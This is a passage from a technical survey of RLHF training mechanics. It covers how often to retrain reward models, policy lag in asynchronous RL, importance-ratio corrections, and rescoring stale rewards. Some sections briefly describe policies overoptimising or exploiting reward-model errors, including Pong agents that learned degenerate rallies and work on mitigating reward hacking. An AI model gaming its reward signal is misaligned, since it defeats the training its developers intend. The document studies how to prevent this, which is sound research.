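|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained by the full method. Moving the reference also loosens the constraint on the policy, so the team tried lower values of the KL coefficient β with a fixed reference. Lowering β improved ordinary PPO, but not to the level of the full method.

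The remaining 4.2 points could come from retraining the reward model, from combining the changes, or from chance. A difference of this size between two single runs is weak evidence, because the standard deviations between seeds in the main experiment were 1.7 to 2.7 points.

The importance weights are unlikely to explain the gain, because raising them to the power 0.001 makes them nearly equal. A pair with a log ratio of 100 gets a weight of e^0.1, or about 1.1, and one with a log ratio of −100 gets about 0.9. The second kind of smoothing replaces w with w/(0.9 + 0.1w) before applying the power, which caps the final weight at about 1.002. Ackermann and colleagues describe the exponent as roughly equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the ratios over a response's 106 tokens, but that would require an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009, which is nine times as large.

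Their tests of other exponents support the same conclusion. Using two stages and no second smoothing, they obtained win rates of 74.3% with an exponent of 0.001, 70.0% with 0.003, 74.3% with 0.01 and 72.2% with 0.03, compared with 64.4% for ordinary PPO. At 0.03, a log ratio of 100 gives a weight of about 20, which is far from uniform, yet the policy did no better than with nearly equal weights.

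Ackermann and colleagues report no language model run in which they retrained the reward model with equal weights on all comparisons. Such a run might also improve the policy, because two reward models trained on the same comparisons can make different errors if they start from different random values or see the data in a different order. A policy that has learned to exploit one model's errors would then lose reward under the other. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes a design in which all reward models use the same hyperparameters, random seed and data order, which would rule out differences in seed or data order as the cause of an improvement.

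The strongest evidence for the importance weights themselves comes from the team's toy task, which used exact weights. In this task, the policy chooses a point on a plane and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. Each retraining made the reward model more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the best possible reward after three stages, while ordinary PPO stagnated. The language model results support the method as a whole, especially moving the KL reference, but they don't show that importance weighting works at that scale.

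### How often to retrain

Gao and colleagues' formula implies that shorter rounds are always better, if its assumptions hold. Experiments with language models have produced conflicting results on this, partly because they differ in what they refresh.

| Study | Time between refreshes | New labels per refresh | What the policy does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | 6,000 PPO steps | 1,000 | Restarts, continues or interpolates |
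| Ackermann and colleagues | 25,000 to 100,000 responses | None | Continues |
| Ye and Benton, fine-tuned graders | 250 to 800 steps | 1,500 to 10,000 | Continues |
| Asghari and colleagues, periodic | 400 batches of choices | 25,600 | Restarts |
| Asghari and colleagues, online | 1 batch of choices | 64 | Continues |

Ackermann and colleagues found that retraining after 100,000 responses gave a better final gold score than retraining after 25,000 or 50,000, and a better score at the same KL divergence. The value function was inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 responses after each reset, which they suggest explains the result. Those responses make up 80% of a 25,000-response interval but only 20% of a 100,000-response one. Early in training, a shorter interval could still be useful if developers can run only a few updates.

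This result may not apply when each refresh brings new labels. The team's retraining adds no information about quality, so there is less to gain from doing it more often. The result also may not apply to GRPO, which has no value function to relearn. Because each retraining moves the KL reference, shorter intervals constrain the policy's drift less. The comparison used one seed and changed all of these factors together.

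Asghari and colleagues take the opposite view, that periodic retraining helps more as the period gets shorter, but their periodic runs used only one interval. Their online method updates the reward model far more often, but it also continues training the same policy, adds a positive number to the training signal and uses different pairs of responses. A variant that collects choices on the pairs its reward model is most uncertain about needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline method's result with 200,000. That gain reflects both frequent updates and better selection of pairs.

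Shorter intervals require more total training when the policy restarts each time, because each new policy in the periodic method trains on all the data so far. Seven periods require 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 periods' worth of training. Dividing the same data into fourteen periods half as long raises the total to the equivalent of 52.5 original periods. A policy that continues training instead of restarting would need only about seven original periods' worth in either case.

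Ye and Benton report that their results were robust to reasonable interval lengths. However, their settings for the stories varied the number of assessments as well as the interval, so comparing them does not isolate the interval's effect. The setting with the most assessments used 20,000 at the start and 10,000 more every 800 steps, and achieved the full improvement. Two settings with 500-step intervals and far fewer assessments reached about 80% of that improvement and became unstable in later rounds.

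The type of reward model had a clearer effect. Ye and Benton trained one to predict only the stronger model's numerical score, using as much data as in the heaviest setting. Each refresh made it more accurate on the current policy, but each time the policy overoptimised against it within 200 steps. If the reward model were refreshed every 800 steps, most of each round would come after overoptimisation had set in. The graders trained on the full written assessments were much more robust.

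Developers can use measurements of the current policy to decide when to refresh. Ye and Benton derive an approximate test from the policy update. For a small step,

change in true score ≈ step size × E[true score × advantage]

where the advantage comes from the reward model and the average is over the policy's responses. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write two responses, with advantages of 1 and −1. If their true scores are 6 and 2, the average product is 2 and the true score should rise. If the true scores are 2 and 6, the product is −2 and the reward model is training the policy in the wrong direction.

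The team needed around 1,000 graded responses for a clean estimate from the test, and in some later rounds the true score fell even though the correlation was positive. Checking the true score directly is simpler. The team did this every 50 steps with 100 graded responses, or 1,000 over 500 steps, while a refresh in their lightest setting used 1,500.

With human labellers, the supply of labels also limits how often developers can refresh the reward model. If people made the 200,000 choices in Asghari and colleagues' online method, in batches of 64, developers would have to wait for their responses before each of 3,125 updates. Anthropic collected about 4,400 new helpfulness comparisons per week during its weekly rounds. At that rate, people could label enough data each week for almost three of Ye and Benton's smallest refreshes, if writing a detailed assessment took no longer than choosing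 between two responses.

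## Old samples: how much policy lag each kind of reward tolerates

A policy may train on hundreds of batches of samples between two refreshes of the reward model. In fast training systems, many of those samples come from earlier versions of the policy. Policy lag is the number of updates between the version that generated a sample and the version training on it.

### Why fast systems accept lag

A program that alternates between generating and training must wait for the longest response in every batch. Reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens for some prompts and far fewer for others, so many machines sit idle while the last responses finish. Asynchronous programs avoid the wait by generating on some machines while others train. *PipelineRL* (2025) traces the approach to game-playing systems such as OpenAI Five, which learned to play Dota 2. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning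 from Human Feedback* (2025) says asynchronous training also makes it easier to spread a run across several data centres, because the machines can exchange weights less often.

In *AReaL*, Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 250 steps, with a rule-based checker as the reward. A run took 57.7 hours when generation and training alternated and 25.4 hours when they overlapped. The resulting models scored 63.0 and 63.1 respectively on AIME24, a set of competition problems.

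*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes generation staleness, which arises because the policy can change while a response is still being written, from waiting staleness, which arises because it can change again while the finished response waits for the trainer. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO lengthens the wait because it can't calculate an advantage until every response in the group is complete. Even when generation and training don't overlap, lag arises if the program makes several updates from one batch. With eight updates per batch, the last one uses samples that are seven updates old.

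Some systems, including AReaL, load new policy weights partway through generating a response. The response then contains tokens from different versions of the policy, so the system must record each token's probability under the version that generated it.

Developers usually set a maximum lag. Fu and colleagues do this by limiting how far generation can run ahead. If the policy has reached version i, each training step uses B responses, and the maximum lag is η steps, the total number of responses requested so far, N, must satisfy

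⌊(N − 1)/B⌋ ≤ i + η

With B = 512, i = 10 and η = 4, the program can have requested at most 7,680 responses, enough for 15 training steps. Setting η to 0 restores alternating generation and training. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025), however, describes a system that generates and trains at the same time, using only samples from the current policy. A program can do this, for example, by computing gradients on finished responses while others are still being generated, and updating the weights only after the whole batch is done.

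### Token ratios and sequence ratios

The importance ratio corrects for lag by reweighting old samples to match the current policy. The exact correction for a whole response is the sequence ratio, which is the product of the ratios of its T tokens:

w = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T

Weighting by w gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient as long as the old policy could have produced every response. But small changes compound over a long response. If each token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 1.001, the product is about 2.7. If each has a ratio of 0.999, the product is about 0.37. The first response then counts more than seven times as much as the second, although their ratios differ by only 0.2% per token. Over 10,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.001 per token gives a product of about 22,000.

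A few responses can then dominate an update. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure this with the effective sample size:

ESS = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Eight responses with equal weights have an effective sample size (ESS) of 8. If seven have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 20, the ESS is 27²/407, or about 1.8, and the gradient estimate is roughly as noisy as one from two fresh responses.

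Weighting each token by its own ratio avoids the product and greatly reduces the variance, but it introduces bias. Suppose the old policy began 50% of its responses with "First" and the current policy begins 80% that way, while the probabilities of later tokens stay the same. Responses that begin with "First" are now 1.6 times as common, so all their tokens should have a weight of 1.6. Token ratios give "First" that weight but give every later token a weight of 1.

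### Clipping and truncation

Developers add further bias on purpose to limit the variance.

| Correction | Effect on a sample | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence ratio | Weights the response by the product of its token ratios | None | Very high for long responses |
| Token ratio | Weights each token by its own ratio | Ignores changes in the probability of the other tokens | Much lower |
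| PPO clipping | Stops a token's contribution once its ratio passes the limit in the direction its advantage favours | Discards signal from tokens that have already changed | Lower, but large ratios with negative advantages remain |
| Truncation at c | Replaces any ratio above c with c | Underweights samples that the current policy favours | Limited by c |
| Masking | Drops samples with extreme ratios | Ignores those samples entirely | Lower, with fewer samples left |

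If a token has a ratio of 5 and a positive advantage, it contributes no gradient under PPO with a clip range of 0.2. Truncating the ratio at 2 still makes the token more probable, but with a weight of 2 instead of 5. In the ESS example, truncating the weight of 20 to 8 raises the effective sample size from 1.8 to 3.2.

Khatri and colleagues compared these approaches in an early version of their recipe. Replacing a clipped token-level loss with truncated token ratios, or with clipped sequence-level ratios, substantially raised the estimated ceiling on the pass rate. In the finished recipe, the choice of loss mainly affected efficiency.

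Another drawback of ordinary clipping is that it keeps the current policy close to the one that generated the samples, which is outdated when the samples are old. Fu and colleagues therefore use a "decoupled" objective with three policies: the one that generated the sample (π_behav), a recent one (π_prox) and the one being trained (π). The weight π_prox/π_behav corrects for the sample's age, and clipping applies only to π/π_prox. Suppose a token's probability was 0.10 when an old policy generated it, 0.20 at the start of the current training step, and 0.21 now. Its ordinary ratio is 2.1, so if its advantage were positive, clipping at 1.2 would stop the policy from learning from it. Under the decoupled objective, the clipped ratio is 1.05, so the token still contributes, with a total weight of 2 × 1.05 = 2.1.

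The correction fails if the program uses the wrong "old" probabilities. Some programs calculate them by running the current policy on the samples just before an update. With one update per batch, this compares the policy with itself, so every ratio is 1 and clipping never acts, however old the samples are. Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, found this fault in runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, where the generator received new weights every 96 updates. Three runs without a working correction peaked at 73% to 74% accuracy and ended at 11.4%, 28.0% and 9.9%. Truncated token ratios based on the probabilities recorded during generation gave 76.4%, 78.1% and 78.5%.

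### Lag and numerical mismatch

The ratio can differ from 1 even when there is no lag. Most systems use one program to generate text quickly and another to train, and the two can calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights. Let q be the probability that the generation software recorded for a token. Let π_then be the probability that the training software gives it with the weights that wrote it, and π_now the probability with the current weights. Then

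log(π_now/q) = log(π_now/π_then) + log(π_then/q)

The term log(π_now/π_then) comes from policy lag and disappears when the generator has the latest weights, but log(π_then/q) remains because it comes from the software. In the 1,000-token example, either term could produce a ratio of 1.001 per token.

Developers can reduce lag by sending new weights to the generators more often, and numerical mismatch by using more precise or better-matched calculations. Khatri and colleagues' recipe uses a 32-bit last layer to reduce mismatch, which tends to be largest in that layer. *RLAX* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B, differences between the two sets of probabilities spiked when reward learning became unstable. A method that recomputed the probabilities to bring them into closer numerical agreement suppressed the spikes.

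A ratio based on q corrects for lag and mismatch together, so if adding it stabilises a run, the improvement doesn't show how much of the instability came from lag.

### How much lag runs with verifiers tolerate

Fu and colleagues varied the maximum lag when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths, with and without the decoupled objective. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Maximum lag, in training steps | AIME24, ordinary PPO | AIME24, decoupled | MATH-500, ordinary PPO | MATH-500, decoupled |
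|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | – | 89.2 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 66.9 | 89.5 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

With the decoupled objective, a lag of up to 8 steps lowered scores by at most one point on either AIME24 or MATH-500. At longer lags, AIME24 scores fell while MATH-500 scores barely changed. Ordinary PPO did worse at a lag of 4 than at 8 or 16, probably because of one unusually bad run, since the team used a single seed. Each training step contains several updates, so a limit of 8 steps allows a policy lag of more than 8 updates.

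Khatri and colleagues pause their trainers if they get k steps ahead of the generators. They also settled on k = 8, which worked best for an 8-billion-parameter model on maths. They compared this design, which sends new weights to the generators after every update, with one that generates a large batch and then makes several updates from it. The two reached similar performance ceilings, but the first needed less computation to get there.

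The effect of lag depends on how far the policy moves in each update, so the agreement on 8 does not make it a general limit. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning rate and the number of updates between weight transfers to the generators. With S updates between transfers, lag rises from 0 to S − 1 and then returns to 0. The runs used GRPO without further corrections for old samples, and a run counted as collapsed if its reward dropped abruptly and severely. Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters gave identical results.

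| Learning rate | Transfer every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Collapsed at 32 | Collapsed at 32 | Collapsed at 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Collapsed at 64 | Collapsed at 64 | Collapsed at 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Collapsed at 160 | Collapsed at 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | Collapsed at 320 |

Runs were stable when the interval between weight transfers multiplied by the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when this product was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Doubling the interval therefore required roughly halving the learning rate. The generator's weights differ from the trainer's by the sum of the updates since the last transfer, and the learning rate scales each update.

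Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended on the learning rate, not the interval. A run with a low learning rate can improve for hundreds of updates and still collapse, so it may look stable in a short test. The times are approximate because the team dated each collapse to a weight transfer. Most settings had one seed, though three seeds gave consistent results for the 3-billion-parameter model at an interval of 32.

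The threshold does not hold in other setups. In Pan's uncorrected runs with an interval of 64, the product was 1.28 × 10⁻⁴, forty times the value at which the Llama models collapsed, but accuracy after 100 updates was still 74% to 78%. A longer run with the same interval peaked at 82.2% and had fallen to 72.3% by update 300, so the shorter runs may have stopped before accuracy fell.

Truncation doesn't always prevent collapse. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths with a lag of 10 steps and truncated its sequence ratios at 8, the setting that had delayed collapse longest in their tests. The effective sample size fell first, then the KL divergence between the generating and training policies rose sharply and accuracy dropped. Their remedy lowers the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the effective sample size, so the learning rate halves when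 the effective sample size falls to a quarter of its usual value. It also changes the baseline to reduce variance. They report stable training with lags of up to 128 steps.

*GAC* (2026) reports a similar gain from controlling how closely successive gradients align. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 53.7% on reasoning tests at a lag setting of 16, and 53.8% without lag. Other corrections scored 4 to 5 points lower, and ordinary GRPO collapsed at a setting of 32.

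Tolerating lag is worthwhile only if the time saved outweighs any loss in progress per step. In *RLAX*, allowing more lag cut the average step from 75 to 45 seconds, so the faster run stays ahead unless progress per step falls by more than 40%. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* found that a higher lag limit slowed improvement early in training. *RLAX* warns of the same effect, although its main experiments did not show it.

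Some apparent effects of lag have other causes. In *DORA* (2026), 58.9% of samples with no lag were correct, compared with 55.6% of samples with a lag of 1. Harder problems lead to longer responses, which are more likely to overlap with a weight update, and the gap vanished among problems of equal difficulty. This comparison rules out a difference in the samples' quality, but it does not measure how well the policy learns from them. Pan describes four runs at a lag of 32 whose reward fell to zero because a faulty queue supplied the first batch for 33 updates in a row. Two runs with the same lag but a new batch for every update learned steadily and reached 67% to 68% on held-out problems.

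### Lag with a frozen reward model

There are fewer experiments with learned rewards. The most detailed is in *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which appeared when published work on human feedback still alternated generation with training. The team trained a 410-million-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts. They fitted a reward model once, to comparisons labelled by a larger gold reward model, and kept it fixed while the policy trained. Every run made 256 updates of 512 samples each. The policy generated enough samples for N updates at a time, with N between 1 and 64. At N = 64, the lag reached 63 updates and the policy generated new samples only four times per run.

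PPO's win rate, as judged by the gold reward model, was about the same at N = 1 and N = 2 and fell as N increased further. But when win rate was plotted against KL divergence from the initial model, every value of N followed roughly the same curve. Lag slowed the policy's progress along the curve but didn't make its responses worse at a given KL divergence.

Online DPO, in which the reward model ranks pairs of the policy's own responses, tolerated lag best. At N = 64 it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. Larger policies also tolerated more lag.

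The team then compared training without lag to overlapping generation and training, which introduced a lag of one update. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained against a fixed reward model beat human-written responses 57.2% of the time with or without the lag, and overlapping took 38% less time. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K with an exact-match checker scored 52.6% with the lag and 52.2% without it. A lag of one update therefore did no measurable harm with either kind of reward.

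In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested longer intervals on both kinds of task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on maths problems scored by a checker, and separately on chat prompts scored by Athene-RM-8B, an off-the-shelf reward model that they did not retrain. The table lists accuracy on MATH-500, results on two chat benchmarks (AlpacaEval and ArenaHard), and the model that judged the responses.

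| New weights for the generator | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | ArenaHard, GPT-4 | ArenaHard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every update | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Every 5 updates | – | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | Too unstable | Too unstable | Too unstable |
| Never | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |

On maths, an interval of 100 updates did as well as an interval of 1. On chat, intervals of 5 and 10 did much better than training without new samples on most measures, but GPT-4o scored the interval of 10 clearly lower on ArenaHard. The team found an interval of 100 too unstable with its chat settings.

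This is the closest available comparison of the two kinds of reward, and it seems to favour the verifier, but the tasks also differed in their training settings and amount of data. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, which 32 updates covered in full, so with an interval of 100 they would have gone through the prompts about three times between weight transfers. The maths runs drew on roughly 260,000 problems. The instability at 100 may therefore have come from repetition or the chat settings rather than the reward model.

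The results also concern DPO, which does not use importance ratios. Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only on fresh samples. They note that the theoretical argument for PPO's per-token importance ratios assumes a separate advantage for each token, but GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole response.

All the reward models in these experiments were frozen, so the results show how well a policy learns from old samples when the scoring rule stays the same. The experiments do not test what happens when developers replace the reward model while old samples are still in use.

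### Why correcting policy lag leaves reward lag

Policy lag is usually much shorter than the time between reward models. Fu and colleagues usually limit policy lag to 8 training steps for maths, while Llama 2's PPO runs used one reward model for at least 200 iterations. Policy lag falls whenever the generators receive new weights, but reward lag can keep growing until developers retrain the reward model.

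An importance ratio changes how much each sample counts but leaves its score alone. Let r₁ be the frozen reward model's score. With exact sequence ratios w,

E_old[w · r₁ · ∇log π] = E_π[r₁ · ∇log π]

The left side averages over samples from the old policy, and the right side over samples from the current one. The correction recovers the gradient that fresh samples would give, which still uses r₁. If r₁ scores the current policy's responses incorrectly, the corrected update has the same error.

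The length example shows this with numbers. The current policy writes 250 or 350 words with equal probability, and the frozen reward model scores these responses 5 and 7. Suppose an earlier version wrote the samples, and 75% of them have 250 words. The importance ratios are 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 for the shorter responses and 0.5/0.25 = 2 for the longer ones. The reweighted average score is

0.75 × 0.67 × 5 + 0.25 × 2 × 7 = 6

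This is exactly the average that the current policy would get on fresh samples, so the correction for policy lag is perfect. The advantages are −1 for 250 words and 1 for 350 words, so training makes responses longer. But the true rewards are 3.75 and 1.75, with an average of 2.75, so the true advantages are 1 and −1, and training should make responses shorter.

Noukhovitch and colleagues' results are consistent with this separation. A larger reward model reduced overoptimization in their runs but did not make the policy more tolerant of old samples.

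Faster training can increase reward lag. In their PPO runs, policies trained with less policy lag moved along the curve of win rate against KL divergence in fewer updates. Asynchronous systems also make more updates per hour. If labellers deliver new comparisons once a week, a system that trains twice as fast can move the policy much further from the reward model's data before the next refresh. Developers who make training asynchronous may therefore need to refresh the reward model more often, or stop each round at a set number of updates or KL divergence.

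When developers replace the reward model while samples are waiting for the trainer, those samples have both kinds of lag, because their scores come from the old reward model. If the maximum lag is 8 updates and the reward model is replaced every 200 updates, at most 8 of every 200 batches, or 4%, have old scores. Asghari and colleagues' online method updates the reward model after every batch, so a lag of even one update would give every sample an old score.

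## Old scores: what a new reward model does to stored rewards and baselines

When developers replace a reward model, its old rewards stay in the training program. Some are stored with samples waiting for the trainer. Others have already shaped the value function, the running averages that normalize rewards, and the optimizer's record of past gradients.

### Why an importance ratio cannot repair an old score

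Suppose the policy wrote four responses to a prompt just before a refresh.

| Response | Old score | Old advantage | New score | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Both sets of scores average 1.0, but response 1 drops from the highest score to the lowest. An update with the old scores makes response 1 more likely and responses 3 and 4 less likely, the opposite of what an update with the new scores would do. The average product of new score and old advantage is (0.4 − 0.7 − 0.6)/4 = −0.225, so by Ye and Benton's approximation, the update with the old scores lowers the policy's average score under the new reward model.

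The importance ratio can't prevent this, because language models give every response a positive probability and the ratio is therefore always positive. If the policy has become half as likely to write response 1, the ratio of 0.5 reduces the response's old advantage from 1.0 to 0.5. Reaching −0.6 would require a ratio of −0.6. Clipping and masking can reduce a response's contribution to zero but can't reverse it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation only changes the advantage from 1.0 to 1.63.

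A single old score can also distort the advantages of responses that have new scores. If response 1 keeps its old score of 2.0 while the other three have new scores, the group's mean rises from 1.0 to 1.4. The advantage of response 3 then falls from 0.4 to zero, and that of response 4 from 0.2 to −0.2.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention that any large error in one response's score can have the same effect. In their summarization runs, which used a frozen reward model and a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, the share of responses whose advantage had a different sign under a gold reward model grew during training. Developers could use stored responses to make the same comparison between an old reward model and its replacement, and count how many advantages would change sign.

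Ono and colleagues also propose multiplying each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, which, unlike the importance ratio, can be negative. Here Δ is the smallest change to the weights of the reward model's final layer that would flip the advantage's sign, and ε is the size of the error to guard against. With Δ = 0.25, the multiplier is 0.6 for ε = 0.1 and −1 for ε = 0.5. The method raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy from 21.0% to 60.0%, but made almost no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy (66.0% compared with 66.9%). The multiplier depends only on the current reward model, so it can identify advantages whose sign a small change to that model would flip, but it can't provide the information about the response that new labels would.

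### Rescoring or discarding stored samples

The direct remedy is to rescore each stored prompt and response with the new reward model and recalculate the group means and advantages. The importance ratios stay valid because they depend only on the policy. With a ratio of 0.5, response 1 now contributes 0.5 × −0.6 = −0.3, which corrects for both the old score and the policy lag. PPO programs that subtract the KL penalty from the reward must store the reward model's score separately so that they can replace it.

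Rescoring is fast when the reward model outputs a number directly, because it processes all the tokens of a finished response at once, whereas the policy has to generate them one after another. Ackermann and colleagues did not rescore samples, but their timings give an idea of the difference. With a 1-billion-parameter policy on eight GPUs, they calculated importance weights for about 278,000 pairs of responses in around 10 minutes, or about 1 millisecond per response. Rescoring would take similar work, since their reward model was the same size as the policy. PPO took 169 minutes for 100,000 responses, or about 100 milliseconds each, most of it spent generating text. A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score loses much of this speed advantage.

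Discarding the stored samples is simpler when there are few of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that PPO and GRPO learn from recently generated samples instead of keeping scores in a replay buffer, a large store of past experience. In the earlier example, with a maximum lag of 8 updates and a new reward model every 200 updates, discarding wastes at most 4% of the samples. At 512 responses per batch and the speed above, that is about seven minutes of work in a round of nearly three hours. Responses the policy is still generating can stay because they don't have a score yet.

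Rescoring is the better choice if the samples were slow to produce, as when an agent spends an hour on each task, or if the reward model changes often. With a new reward model after every batch and a lag of one update, a program that discarded samples with old scores would have nothing left to train on. The program could also wait to score responses until the trainer collects them, so that the scores are always current.

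Discarding old scores takes more work when they are in a replay buffer. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) gives pseudocode for a buffer of K batches. At each step, the program removes a random batch for training and puts the newest one in its place. A batch stays in the buffer for K steps on average, with no upper limit. With K = 8, about 4% of batches are still there after 24 steps. Emptying the buffer at each reward model refresh would remove the old scores, but the program would have to generate K batches before it could train again.

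### Changing rewards in games and simulated robots

Researchers faced the problem of changing rewards before they applied human feedback to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared video clips one or two seconds long, the researchers continuously trained a reward model on those choices, and the agent learned from the model's latest predictions.

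In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, because the agent's behaviour changed while the comparisons did not. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

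Because the reward kept changing, the team preferred policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, which others had used successfully with changing rewards. For Atari, each update used just five steps of play from each of 16 copies of the game, so the agent was learning from small, fresh batches and had hardly any scores from earlier versions of the reward model.

*PEBBLE* (2021) instead keeps old experience. Its agents use a replay buffer to train a network that predicts the total future reward of each action. If the buffer holds rewards from several versions of the reward model, the network has to fit contradictory targets. Similar actions might have a reward of 2.0 from one version and 0.4 from the next. *PEBBLE* therefore relabels the whole buffer with the new version after every reward model update. In an ablation on a simulated four-legged robot, with ten runs per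 setting, relabelling improved performance.

This is direct evidence for rescoring, but it comes from a setting where the agent reuses experience many times and the buffer can contain data collected under many reward models. Language model training usually uses each sample within a few updates. Ackermann and colleagues replaced the reward model but then generated new responses, and Ono and colleagues never replaced it, so neither study compares old and new scores on the same stored samples. For language models, the argument for rescoring therefore rests on the arithmetic above, and the benefit could be small when the lag is short.

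### Offsets that the comparisons leave free

A new reward model can disturb training even if it ranks every response as the old one did. Let r be the old reward model and suppose its replacement is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

where c(x) is a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. Bradley–Terry training constrains only the difference between two responses' scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so c(x) cancels, and each retraining may change it. Shifting the scores so that human demonstrations average 0, as InstructGPT's developers did, fixes only the average offset. One prompt's scores could still rise by 3 while another's fall by 3.

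If one reward model scores the whole group, GRPO's baseline removes the offset, since adding c(x) to every score also adds it to their mean. This fails if the reward model is replaced partway through scoring a group. Suppose the old reward model would score four responses 1, 2, 1 and 2, and the new one would add 3 to each. If the new one scores only the last two, the recorded scores are 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the advantages are −2, −1, 1 and 2 instead of the correct −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The change of reward model makes the second response look worse than average and the third look better.

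### The value function after a refresh

PPO's value function has learned to predict the old scores, including their offsets. In the first example, it would predict about 1.0 for the prompt. If the new reward model gives the scores in the table plus an offset of 3, the responses receive 3.4, 4.0, 4.4 and 4.2. Subtracting the prediction gives advantages of 2.4, 3.0, 3.4 and 3.2, so the update reinforces all four responses, including the worst. With an offset of −3, the update would suppress all four.

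If every token in a response has the same advantage, this error is zero on average. An equal push towards every response cancels out, because the probabilities have to sum to one:

E_π[c(x) · ∇log π(y | x)] = c(x) · ∇ Σ_y π(y | x) = 0

The cancellation holds for the average over all possible responses, but a batch contains only a few. In the example, the offset raises the average squared advantage from 0.14 to 9.14, so the gradient estimate has very roughly 65 times the variance. Whitening the whole batch removes an offset only if all prompts share it.

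Many PPO programs also introduce a lasting bias through generalized advantage estimation. This method calculates a token's advantage by adding up the value function's errors at that token and all later ones, with each error multiplied by λ once for every token of distance. If every prediction is 3 too low, the error appears only at the last token, where the program compares the prediction with the actual reward. With λ = 0.95, the last token's advantage is 3 too high, and the advantage of a token 50 places earlier is 0.23 too high. The excess is larger for tokens closer to the end, so predictions that are too low favour shorter responses, and predictions that are too high favour longer ones. With λ = 1 there is no such bias. This follows from the formula, and the size of the bias in a real run would depend on how quickly the value function adapts.

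Developers can replace the old predictions in several ways. They can reset the value function, as Ackermann and colleagues did, which leaves it inaccurate for a while. Their ablation of the reset alone kept the old reward model, so it doesn't show what would happen if the reward model changed and the value function was kept. Developers can also initialize the value function from the new reward model, as InstructGPT's developers did at the start of training. The value function then starts with some information about the new offsets. A third option is to rescore stored responses and train the value function on them for a while before resuming policy training. That would shorten the period of poor advantages and take little compute, since it doesn't require generating new text.

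### Scale, running averages and optimizer state

The scale of the scores can change too. Under the Bradley–Terry model, disagreement among labellers determines the scale. If 88% of them prefer one response, for example, its score is 2 higher. But in many simulated experiments, including those of Ackermann and colleagues, the response with the higher gold score is always labelled as preferred. Once a reward model ranks such a pair correctly, increasing the difference from 2 to 4 lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.02, and increasing it further lowers the loss again, so the scale depends on when training stops.

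If the new reward model doubles every score, the correct advantages double as well. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the change, as long as one reward model scored the whole group. A value function that still predicts the old average V gives

2r − V = 2(r − V) + V

so its error is V itself. A prompt with an old average of 4 gets an unwanted offset of 4, and one with an average of −2 gets an offset of −2. A change of scale also alters how strongly a given β constrains the policy.

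Christiano and colleagues normalized the reward model's output to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, partly because comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the rewards. They used three reward models at a time and normalized each one's output separately before averaging, so that a model with larger scores would not dominate the average.

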